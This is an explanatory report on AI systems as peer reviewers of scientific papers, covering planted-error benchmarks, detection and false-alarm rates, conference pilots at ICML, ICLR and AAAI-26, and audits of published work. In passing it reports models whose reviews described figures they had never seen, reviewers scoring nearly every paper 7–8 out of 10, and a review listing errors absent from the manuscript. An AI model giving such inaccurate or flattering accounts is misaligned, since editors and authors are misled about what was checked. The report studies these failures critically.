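The number of errors a model finds also depends on the prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models of about the same age a one-sentence instruction to write a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With a 978-line prompt listing what to check, Opus found 53.3% and Gemini 37.3%, while GPT-5.5's rate barely changed. In Alharbi's test, adding an instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised the detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. A journal that tries one model with a casual prompt could therefore badly underestimate what such systems can do.

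### Errors inside the paper and errors outside it

Zubeldia and colleagues made four copies of each paper. They left one clean and planted up to four errors in each of the others: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general fault, such as a method that doesn't match the results. Their own system, SKEPTHICAL, uses separate components to check for these kinds of error. It retrieves and reads the cited papers, tests equations with algebra software and runs code to check the numbers. The table shows the percentage of errors that some of the systems found in the astrophysics papers.

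| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| The same model and long prompt, with tools | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

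Numerical errors were the easiest for most systems to find, because the paper itself contains the evidence. Percentages that add up to more than 100, for example, can't be right, whatever the subject. Writing and running code helped Opus find even more of these errors.

Citation errors were the hardest to find. If a paper reverses what an earlier study found, its own text may be consistent, and a reviewer can catch the mistake only by checking the earlier study. SKEPTHICAL is required to open the cited papers, and it found far more of these errors than any other system. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, where it found 53.3% of the citation errors, while three systems that were not required to look anything up found between 57.8% and 60.0%. The researchers think the models know the machine-learning literature better. That knowledge would not help them check a source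 published last month.

Each figure for a single error type is based on about 45 errors, so the margins of error are wide. SKEPTHICAL also combines models from three companies, so its lead may come as much from the mix of models as from its tools. A third of the planted errors are deliberately subtle, and a subtle general fault could be a typo that an editor wouldn't mind a reviewer ignoring.

In Alharbi's tests without figures, Pixtral found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08. Neither of the two models tested found any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Both models were worse at finding errors when they could see the figures. When they received only the text, half of their reviews still described figures they had not seen.

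The high scores on clinical trials may partly reflect how standardised trials are. Investigators must randomise patients, account for dropouts and obtain ethical approval, and a model can check these requirements one by one. GeekWeek makes a similar point. The economics test also uses a list of known error types, which its designers don't claim is complete. A new machine learning method may have a flaw that isn't on any list. Rust's 96% is therefore weak evidence about fields without an agreed checklist.

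Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones in any field. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. No model found more than about 21% of them, though those models date from 2025.

### What counts as a hit

Xi and colleagues asked each model for a ranked list of passages that might contain an error, and counted a hit if the planted error was among the first *k*. GPT-5 found 19.2% of the errors with *k* = 3 and 39.1% with *k* = 10. The rate rose only because the model had seven more guesses. A person who has to check each passage could have three times as much work with the longer list.

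Alharbi scored more strictly, requiring a review to identify both where and what the error was, with a quotation to support the match. A lenient scorer might accept "The authors should discuss dropouts", but an editor wouldn't learn from that comment that 8 patients are missing.

Because these tests produce thousands of reviews, an AI model usually scores them, and it can make mistakes. Teo and colleagues' scorer recognised 86.8% of the cases in which their system had correctly found the contradiction. If that rate held for all reviews, a perfect reviewer would score about 87%. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies, and all three agreed on 93.5% of the verdicts. They could all still be wrong, but using models from different companies makes a shared mistake somewhat less likely.

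Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's 99% detection rate comes from papers with a single planted error, and they found that detection gets worse when there are more. The rate may not hold for badly run studies, which seldom have only one error.

Fang and colleagues counted a planted error only if it appeared in the final review. Their model, ProReviewer, reads a paper one section at a time and keeps a log of claims to verify and questions to resolve. Every criticism in the review must cite a log entry. Training rewarded complete, detailed and well-grounded reviews, and scores close to those of human reviewers, but did not specifically reward finding planted errors.

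Human evaluators preferred the system's reviews to all the alternatives on three of four measures of quality, but it missed 73% of the planted errors. The alternatives missed more, so the design seems to help. Still, an editor who read these detailed, carefully referenced reviews could easily assume that the paper had passed a thorough check.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 200 have a fatal error, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of the flawed papers and 30% of the sound ones. That makes 180 correct flags and 240 wrong ones, so only 43% of its flags are right. The wrong flags outnumber the correct ones, despite the lower false alarm rate, because there are four times as many sound papers as flawed ones.

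| Papers with a fatal error | Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 30% | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 200 | 99% | 30% | 198 | 240 | 45% |
| 200 | 90% | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 90% | 30% | 45 | 285 | 14% |

Cutting false alarms to 10% makes a flag much more likely to be correct, while raising detection from 90% to 99% makes little difference. The last row shows the result for a journal that receives few flawed papers. Most published tests still concentrate on detection. Zubeldia and colleagues compared their benchmark with earlier ones, only one of which fully measured false alarms on clean papers.

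In the first row, the reviewer leaves 580 papers unflagged, and 20 of them have a fatal error. An unflagged paper therefore has about a 3% chance of being fatally flawed, compared with 20% before the review. A clean report can be informative if somebody has measured how often the reviewer misses fatal errors, but relying on it for papers unlike those in the test would be unsafe.

A false alarm rate of 30% is plausible. GeekWeek reports that the models in Rust's experiment found fault in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted an error. Zubeldia and colleagues report rates below 10% for most systems, and objections to the mathematics were the main source. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Zubeldia and colleagues examined the objections to clean papers and didn't count those that turned out to be justified.

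Some of the apparent false alarms on trials may have been justified too. The models criticised unaltered papers from journals including *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, most often for drawing conclusions that the results didn't adequately support. Experienced readers make the same complaint about published trials. In Anthropic's software test, some reports that didn't match the answer key were also right. The models reported 316 further bugs that weren't in the benchmark, as judged by another model, and 189 of these had already been fixed or were known to the programs' maintainers.

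An editor with 420 flags may not be able to rely on the reviewer's confidence to choose which to check first. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the models' confidence too poorly calibrated to decide which papers can skip human review. Overall scores can be even less useful. Alharbi's models gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 to every group of papers, including a group of clear rejections that human reviewers had scored at 3.4. When he had a model act as editor, its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6 matched them equally often, and with scores this high, it must have accepted almost every paper.

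Human referees tend to favour authors from famous institutions, but the models in his audit gave practically the same scores whether he attached prestigious affiliations, obscure ones or none. The affiliations also didn't affect how many errors the models found. However, if a model scores nearly every paper between 7 and 8, its scores can reveal little favouritism, so models that are stronger and better at telling good papers from bad would need the same test.

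### The reviewer reads the invented trial

The invented trial suits an adversarial reviewer because leaving out patients who dropped out is a well-known error, and an editor can confirm it from the methods section. A model that finds 96% of the errors in Rust's manuscripts would probably report this one. A useful report would also explain how leaving out those patients could change the result.

The same reviewer would probably also object that the trial is small, that the paper doesn't explain who assessed the relapses, and that the follow-up may have been too short. An editor who doesn't know about dropouts can't tell which objection is the serious one. She could ask for the single fault that would most change the conclusion and the passage that proves it. This saves her time, but GPT-5's results with three and ten guesses suggest a shorter list will leave out some real errors.

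The editor should also give the authors a chance to reply. Suppose they had analysed all 68 patients, and the reviewer complained about dropouts anyway because trials often mishandle them. In a debate, the opponent would point to the correct analysis. Here she has to find it herself or hear it from the authors.

A reviewer that reads only the manuscript will miss the larger trial and any invented data. It may also be unable to tell whether the study went wrong. Гоменюк observes that an error in a paper doesn't always mean a fundamental error in the research. The investigators may have followed all 68 patients to the end but described their analysis badly, and the editor would have to ask them for the data to find out.

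## AI reviewers at conferences and journals

A test with planted errors ends once the AI reviewer has written its report, but at a real conference somebody then has to act on the report and may ignore it, misread it or trust it too much. AI conferences ran the first large trials of AI reviewers because their submissions are growing much faster than the supply of referees. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 12,107 papers in 2025 and 24,371 in 2026, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026).

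Conferences and journals can use an AI reviewer in four ways, which differ in who reads its output and who decides what to do about it.

| Use | Who reads the output | Who decides | Likely cost of a false criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a paper before submission | The authors | The authors | The authors waste some time |
| Feedback on a draft review | The human reviewer | The human reviewer | The reviewer wastes time or makes the review worse |
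| A labelled AI review beside human ones | Authors, reviewers and committee | The committee | The committee may believe it, though human reviewers can object |
| An AI review in place of human ones | The authors and the editor | The editor | The editor may believe it, and only the authors can object |

### Feedback to authors before submission

Authors can benefit from an unreliable AI reviewer because they know their own work and can quickly dismiss objections that make no sense. Google built its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to give authors this kind of feedback. One component divides the paper into parts, such as theory and experiments, and assigns more computing time to the harder ones. Other components check each part closely, with the whole paper for context. A final component merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to confirm that the papers and theorems mentioned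 in the reports exist.

Running a model many times and pooling the results would be simpler, but Jayaram and colleagues explain that it exhausts readers. If each run lists ten possible problems and has a one in ten chance of including a critical one, the reader has to go through about 100 items to find it.

Google offered PAT to authors at the Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC) in November 2025 and at ICML in January 2026. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions once each, and only the authors saw the results. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said PAT had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% had run new experiments because of its comments. At STOC, where authors specialise in proofs, 11.6% of the 124 respondents reported such errors.

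These reports of errors are better evidence than most survey answers, because the authors could check each objection against their own proof and had no reason to invent mistakes in it. But the survey was voluntary, and people may have been more likely to respond if the tool had found an error in their paper. If PAT caught no significant errors in the other submissions, the rate across both conferences would be only about 6%.

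Only 64.8% of ICML respondents and 55.8% of STOC respondents called the feedback mostly or entirely factual, yet 97% of the STOC respondents would use the tool again. An author who knows the proof can dismiss a false objection in a few minutes, and a valid one may lead to a corrected theorem. An editor who can't follow the proof can't tell which objections are false, so the authors' satisfaction is weak evidence that the same reports would help such an editor.

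Jayaram and colleagues also tested a newer version of PAT on 29 real errors in proofs and equations, from 26 mathematics and computer science papers whose authors later corrected or retracted them. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors and PAT found 89.7%. The errors come from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, where the best model of 2025 found about 21% of a wider set of errors. The new test was more lenient because it accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, but much of the improvement is probably real. Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false objections came with those detections.

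Before Google's tool, a more modest one checked papers against the NeurIPS conference's checklist in 2024. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports that many authors who used it complained that it overlooked material already in their paper, and three said its feedback changed when they resubmitted the same text.

### Feedback to reviewers on their drafts

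At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI system commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly divided the submissions into three groups, in which none, half or all of each paper's reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, the system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, commented on any vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, which the reviewer was free to ignore.

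One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table that seemed to contain the answer, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version of Llama and a particular dataset.

The system commented on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 26.6% of them, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. Those 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted fewer than one suggestion in five, so the typical improvement was much smaller.

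Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been in the feedback group. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because nobody had an independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

The system seldom corrected a reviewer's misunderstanding, because its designers allowed this only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. They also didn't let it raise problems the reviewer hadn't mentioned. If a reviewer of the invented trial had overlooked the 8 missing patients, the system would have helped him express his other comments more clearly but wouldn't have pointed out the omission.

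### A labelled AI review beside the human ones

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) gave authors and committee members a complete AI review of each paper that reached full review in the main track. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system reviewed all 22,977 of these papers in less than a day, for less than $1 per paper. OpenAI covered the cost by donating access to its models.

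GPT-5 read each paper in five stages:

1. Story: what problem the paper claims to solve, and whether the evidence supports that claim.
2. Presentation: whether a researcher could follow it.
3. Evaluations: whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate.
4. Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms and tables are right.
5. Significance: how the work compares with published research.

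The model could run code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. It then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identity, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

The AI review carried a clear label, gave no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase. Senior committee members could read all the reviews before deciding which papers advanced, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to the AI review as well as the human ones.

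Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table compares the average ratings of AI and human reviews.

| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors accurately | 0.67 better |
| Raises points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
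| Suggests useful changes to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggests useful changes to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Is thorough | 0.48 better |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Respondents therefore thought the AI reviews were better at finding errors but also more likely to contain them. The averages for human and AI reviews come from partly different groups, because authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because the AI reviewer never gave a low score.

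In written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. People also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow grasp of the field. Some feared that authors would start writing for the AI reviewer, or that human reviewers would lose their skills.

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. This last figure is the most relevant to whether the conference made better decisions, and it suggests that the AI reviews seldom made a difference. But every paper received an AI review, so there is no comparison group to show what the committee would have decided without one.

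Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, proposes that journals measure the influence of AI reports by randomly varying who receives one and comparing how much the reviewers disagree. This doesn't require knowing how good the papers are. But less disagreement wouldn't necessarily mean better reviews, since reviewers who all adopted the same mistake would also disagree less. Gans warns that even a report that arrives after the human reviews can change them if reviewers know in advance what it will check.

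Biswas and colleagues also built a benchmark by planting 783 flaws in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. GPT-5 found 42.9% of the flaws with a single prompt and 63.9% with the full set of stages. Flaws in significance were the hardest to find, which is consistent with the complaints. The significance stage caught 53.2% of them, but the system dropped some when it condensed its findings, and only 44.8% appeared in the final review. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. In a sample of 1,356 citations from the reviews, the researchers found one with the wrong venue and none to an invented work.

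### Replacing human reviews

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared AI reviews with human ones to ask whether journals still routinely need human reviews. As Times Higher Education reports, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before submission to a journal. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote a review to pair with each human one. GPT-5.5 rated the AI review higher in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals ranked ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their judgements.

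Three editors each judged ten pairs, so 87% is 26 of 30 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%, but the range is wider because all three editors read the same pairs. This is still fairly good evidence that editors prefer the AI reviews.

The ratings are much weaker evidence that the AI reviews are right. An editor could reasonably prefer a two-page review that doesn't mention the invented trial's missing patients until its ninth point to a three-line review that covers only those patients. She could also rank the two without checking any of their criticisms against the paper. King says AI reviews are more accurate, but the reported comparison relies on ratings of the reviews, with no answer key for the papers.

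The service is also meant to help authors improve their drafts, and the judges used the service's own criteria. The result is therefore better evidence for giving authors AI feedback than for letting an AI review decide whether a paper is accepted. The same limitation applies to early results presented at the Peer Review Congress, in which AI reviews of submissions to BMJ journals scored 4.0 for constructiveness and human reviews scored 3.0.

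GPT-5.5's perfect score adds very little evidence, because a program that always picked the AI review without reading either one would also reach 100%. The editors preferred the human review in 4 of their 30 judgements, but GPT-5.5 never did, so its score doesn't show that it can recognise such cases. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company than the reviewer, which reduces the risk that a model favours its own writing. But models from different companies can share a bias towards long, orderly text. Researchers could test the judge by adding a false criticism to some of the AI reviews and checking whether its preference changes.

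In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave finds the paper provocative but thinks it claims more than it establishes. He also gave the paper to Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model than the ones King and Worthington used, with their prompt. The resulting report was mostly critical and recommended major revision.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence on correctness. They split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human reviewers.

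The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but they matched or outperformed that reviewer overall because their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. Most of their errors came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield, losing track of material in long papers, and treating minor issues as serious.

The comparison probably favours the AI reviewers somewhat. The researchers limited them to five criticisms, and their format required quotations as evidence. The human reviews averaged nearly nine criticisms and had no such format. A human asked for the five most important problems, with quotations, might also have scored higher. All 82 papers eventually appeared in print, so the study doesn't show whether an AI reviewer would have kept a bad paper out.

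### Reviewers who do not disclose it

Many editors already receive reviews written with AI help, often without knowing it. Frontiers' *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers in the publisher's survey said they used AI. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) gives the rate as 77% in China and 31% in North America.

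Reviewers who say they use AI may only have it correct the grammar of a finished review. That was the most common answer in IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), a survey by a publisher of physics journals, where 73 people chose it and 6 said they had uploaded a whole paper and asked for a review. The Frontiers respondents used AI more extensively. TecnoAndroid reports that 59% of the AI users among them used it to write their reports, which would be about three in ten of all the reviewers surveyed.

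Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by the company Pangram that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this industry estimate has not been peer reviewed. Software that detects AI text also makes mistakes, so the figure could be much too high or much too low.

In an experiment at ICML in 2026, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help from them. The permissive policy made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy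 admitted at least one forbidden use.

With that much rule-breaking, the experiment compares two policies and provides little evidence of how AI affects a review. If many people under the ban used AI anyway, and some people with permission didn't, the two groups may have reviewed in much the same way. The experiment does show that editors can't tell how a review was produced from whether the policy banned AI or partly permitted it.

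TecnoAndroid reports that Giovanni Tripepi, an epidemiologist at Italy's National Research Council, and his colleague Maria Fusaro submitted a paper to an international journal and received two identical reviews. Tripepi concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI system and complained that reviews must be independent. The editor agreed to disregard the reviews and look for new reviewers. This is the researchers' account, and the identical text could have another explanation, such as one person writing both reviews. In a separate case, a journal told the Committee on Publication Ethics, an international body that advises editors, about a review that listed errors the manuscript didn't contain.

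According to TecnoAndroid, *JAMA* forbids reviewers to use AI, Springer Nature asks them not to upload manuscripts to chatbots, and most publishers allow limited use if the reviewer declares it. IOP Publishing says most policies forbid evaluating a manuscript with consumer AI tools, partly to protect confidentiality. AAAI-26 avoided the confidentiality problem by running the AI system itself, under an agreement that OpenAI would not retain the papers. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) argues more generally that journals should govern the use of AI in this way instead of leaving it to each reviewer.

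Hidden AI use also makes errors harder to correct. Jayaram and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has secretly pasted in a false criticism from an AI may defend it to protect their reputation when the authors object. They suggest letting reviewers use AI openly and letting authors flag points that look invented.

### Shared blind spots

Editors ask several people to review a paper because one may notice what another misses. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, all three will miss a given error 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

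Now suppose the reviewers are AI models that learned from similar data, and half of the errors each one misses are missed by all of them. These shared misses make up 10% of all errors, and adding more such reviewers won't catch them. The reviewers' other misses rarely coincide, so only about another 0.1% of errors get past every reviewer.

| Number of reviewers | Errors all of them miss, if misses are independent | Errors all of them miss, if half the misses are shared |
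|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Of 1,000 errors, the three independent reviewers would let 8 through, while the three similar reviewers would let through about 101. An editor who assumed the similar reviewers were independent would be far too confident in a paper that all three had passed.

Adding a weak reviewer who misses different errors helps more here than adding another strong one who misses the same errors. A fourth similar model leaves the share of missed errors at about 10%. A person who finds only 27% of errors, the rate GeekWeek reports for human reviewers on planted errors, would reduce that share to 7.4% if the person's misses were independent of the models'.

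It is uncertain how often real AI reviewers miss the same flaws, but one experiment on AI judges suggests the overlap could be large. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models mark answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best model was right 89.55% of the time. They then combined the top five models into every possible jury of three, and majority voting added only 0.06 percentage points. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

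The judges must therefore have been wrong mostly on the same answers. Some of those shared mistakes could come from errors in the answer key. The top five models also came from two families, so every jury contained at least two models from the same family. Larger models reviewing whole papers might share more or fewer mistakes.

In a study of actual paper reviews, Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of cases, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers, even though the AI reviewers came from three different companies. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI reviewers miss the same errors, since two excellent reviewers would also agree often by finding the same real errors. Still, a second AI review adds less new information than a second human review. Combining AI and human reviewers looks more promising, because about a quarter of the AI reviewers'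 criticisms were not similar to any made by human reviewers.

Shared blind spots are also a problem when authors and conferences use the same model. If authors run the model on their draft and fix everything it finds, the remaining errors are mostly ones it can't detect. The conference will then get a clean report, which is only weak evidence that the paper is sound. Jayaram and colleagues raise a related concern that AI help before submission may remove the obvious faults from weak papers, so that human reviewers have to work harder to tell them from strong ones.

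### Whether a reviewer must be a peer

King and Worthington propose that some journals stop routinely using human reviews. The author would submit the paper with an AI review generated from the journal's official prompt and a reply to that review. The editor could run a second AI review with private prompts and would call on a human reviewer only if necessary. King imagines the process taking a week and a half. He also thinks AI reviewers are franker, because human reviewers, authors and editors try not to offend one another.

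Human reviewing sets a low standard of consistency for AI to beat. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Choosing papers at random at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

An AI reviewer could easily be more consistent than human committees, but that only helps if it is consistently right. Two runs of the same model might agree on a borderline paper and so hide that it is borderline, which a disagreement between two human committees could reveal.

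Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath argues in Times Higher Education that review needs a peer, meaning someone who takes part in the same disputes as the author and can be persuaded. An AI system has no stake in whether a finding is true and can't be embarrassed by a mistake. He also asks who is answerable when its output decides whether a paper is published, since the editor, the publisher and the vendor could each deny responsibility.

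The argument about embarrassment is weaker than it looks, because many journals keep reviewers anonymous and a careless one seldom suffers for it. The question of who answers for the decision is harder to dismiss. An editor could sign every verdict, but if she can't tell whether the AI review is right, her signature gives people someone to blame without improving the decision. To take responsibility in a useful sense, a person must understand the paper well enough to overrule the review. On a specialised subject that person will often be a referee, so King and Worthington's exception for difficult papers may have to cover many of them. Authors may also try to manipulate an AI reviewer, which is another reason to have a person check its report.

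Even King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what counts as good science. He and Worthington warn that AI systems lean towards conventional and majority views, and that AI reviews could push papers towards the same arguments and conclusions. Musgrave describes critics who fear that the prompts would lock in whichever views dominated a field when AI review was introduced. Jayaram and colleagues think the danger is greatest in subjects where debate is central, such as the humanities.

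At present, an unusual paper rejected by one journal may still be accepted by another. Suppose a sound but unorthodox paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at any one journal. If each journal's reviewers judge it independently, it has a 76% chance of acceptance within four attempts. If all four journals rely on the same model and it always gives the same verdict, the chance stays at 30%. Nobody has yet measured whether AI reviewing narrows what journals publish, and because few journals rely on it, any effect may not be visible for years. Under King and Worthington's plan, editors' private prompts would vary the questions, but every journal could still be using the same model.

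## Auditing published papers and re-running their results

An editor who receives an AI review has to decide which of its criticisms to believe. If an AI re-checks a paper's results instead, she has less to decide, because she can compare its result with the published one. If a paper reports a relapse rate of 30% and the same data give 36%, she knows something is wrong without weighing any arguments. But each kind of check covers only part of a scientific claim.

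| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the numbers in a paper | The printed numbers agree with one another | Whether the underlying measurements are right |
| Re-running the code on the data | The released code and data produce the published result | Whether the data are genuine and the analysis suits the question |
| Checking a formal proof | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | Whether the formal statement means what the paper claims |

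Udell (2026), in *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, writes that peer review judges whether a paper is correct, reproducible, novel and significant. Checkers test reproducibility and part of correctness, so a paper can pass every check in the table and still be trivial or repeat what others have published.

The simplest check is to recompute a paper's reported numbers. Chemists who make a compound often report its formula and its measured mass, and the formula determines what the mass should be. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025), the chemist Mathias Christmann used a Python script to check the mass measurements in more than 3,000 papers from the journal *Organic Letters*. Only 40% of the papers had error-free measurements. AI language models helped him write the script, but the script did the checking,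 so other chemists can inspect it and get the same answers. Some of the errors may be typing mistakes, so an error doesn't show that the chemists made the wrong compound.

### Counting errors in published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) used a language model to count objective errors in papers, meaning those with a clear right or wrong answer, such as an incorrect formula or a table that contradicts the text. The checker reads the paper but doesn't run any code. GPT-5 first lists possible mistakes, then re-examines each one in a second pass, removes false alarms and marks any mistake that could change a result or seriously mislead a reader. Other components sort the mistakes by type and suggest corrections. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50.

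The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. An editor therefore learns almost nothing from a flag alone, and needs to know whether any of the mistakes matter. Depending on the venue, between 24% and 36% of the papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake.

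To test the flags, the researchers divided among themselves 60 papers in which the checker had reported a potentially substantive mistake. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flags, a precision of 83.2%. Some false alarms came from errors in the software that converts papers into text. In one paper it dropped a square root sign, so the checker flagged a formula that was correct in the original. The precision figure would be more convincing if outsiders had checked the flags, and it may not hold for papers in which the checker reported no potentially substantive mistake.

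Some of the confirmed mistakes were important. For example, an invalid step in a 2020 ICLR paper undermined three of the paper's four main theoretical results. But the checker was less reliable at judging importance. People classed 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the checker had marked 24 of those 86 as minor.

The checker also missed 40% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted in copies of five of their own papers. If both rates hold for published papers, a paper with 5.9 flags has about 4.9 correctly flagged mistakes and about 8 mistakes in all.

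The suggested corrections were useful, but the paper's summary overstates their reliability. The checker proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct, so it correctly fixed 65% of the mistakes. The summary gives this figure as 75.8%, which is the share of proposed fixes that were correct.

### Whether papers are getting worse

The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose 55%, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average for ICLR papers rose less, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. The NeurIPS increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the averages are based on about 100 papers from each year.

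Longer files could explain part of the increase. NeurIPS didn't require authors to put appendices in the main file until 2024–2025, so later files give the checker more text in which to find mistakes. But when Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, the number of mistakes and the share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake still rose over time, so file length can't be the whole explanation. Those ten pages may contain more equations and tables than they used to, however, and the researchers didn't adjust for that.

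The checker could also have contributed to the rise. Bianchi and colleagues used the same one for every year, so improvements in AI models can't have produced the rise. But it might make more false alarms on recent papers. It had no web search, so it could mistake a dataset released after its training for an error. False alarms could explain the whole rise only if no more than 64% of the flags in 2025 were right, even assuming every flag in 2021 was. That would be a large drop in precision, but the study doesn't report precision by year, so its data can't rule it out. The checker may also have missed fewer real mistakes in newer papers. Mistakes per paper have probably increased, but by an uncertain amount.

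### Re-running the experiments

Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that SAI Labs audited 168 papers accepted for oral presentation at ICML in 2026. AI agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the supporting materials, re-ran experiments where possible and compared the results. Ninety-two of the papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in 34 of those 92, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight.

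The other papers may still be correct. An agent can fail to reproduce a correct result because the data are private, the experiment needs too much computing power, the released code differs from the version used in the paper, or the agent made a mistake. Qazinform doesn't report how often each of these happened.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) suggests that the agents are often the problem. The researchers chose one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers for agents to reproduce. They set in advance how closely an agent had to match each result and how much computing it could use. Four agents each tried every paper once.

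| What the paper's authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

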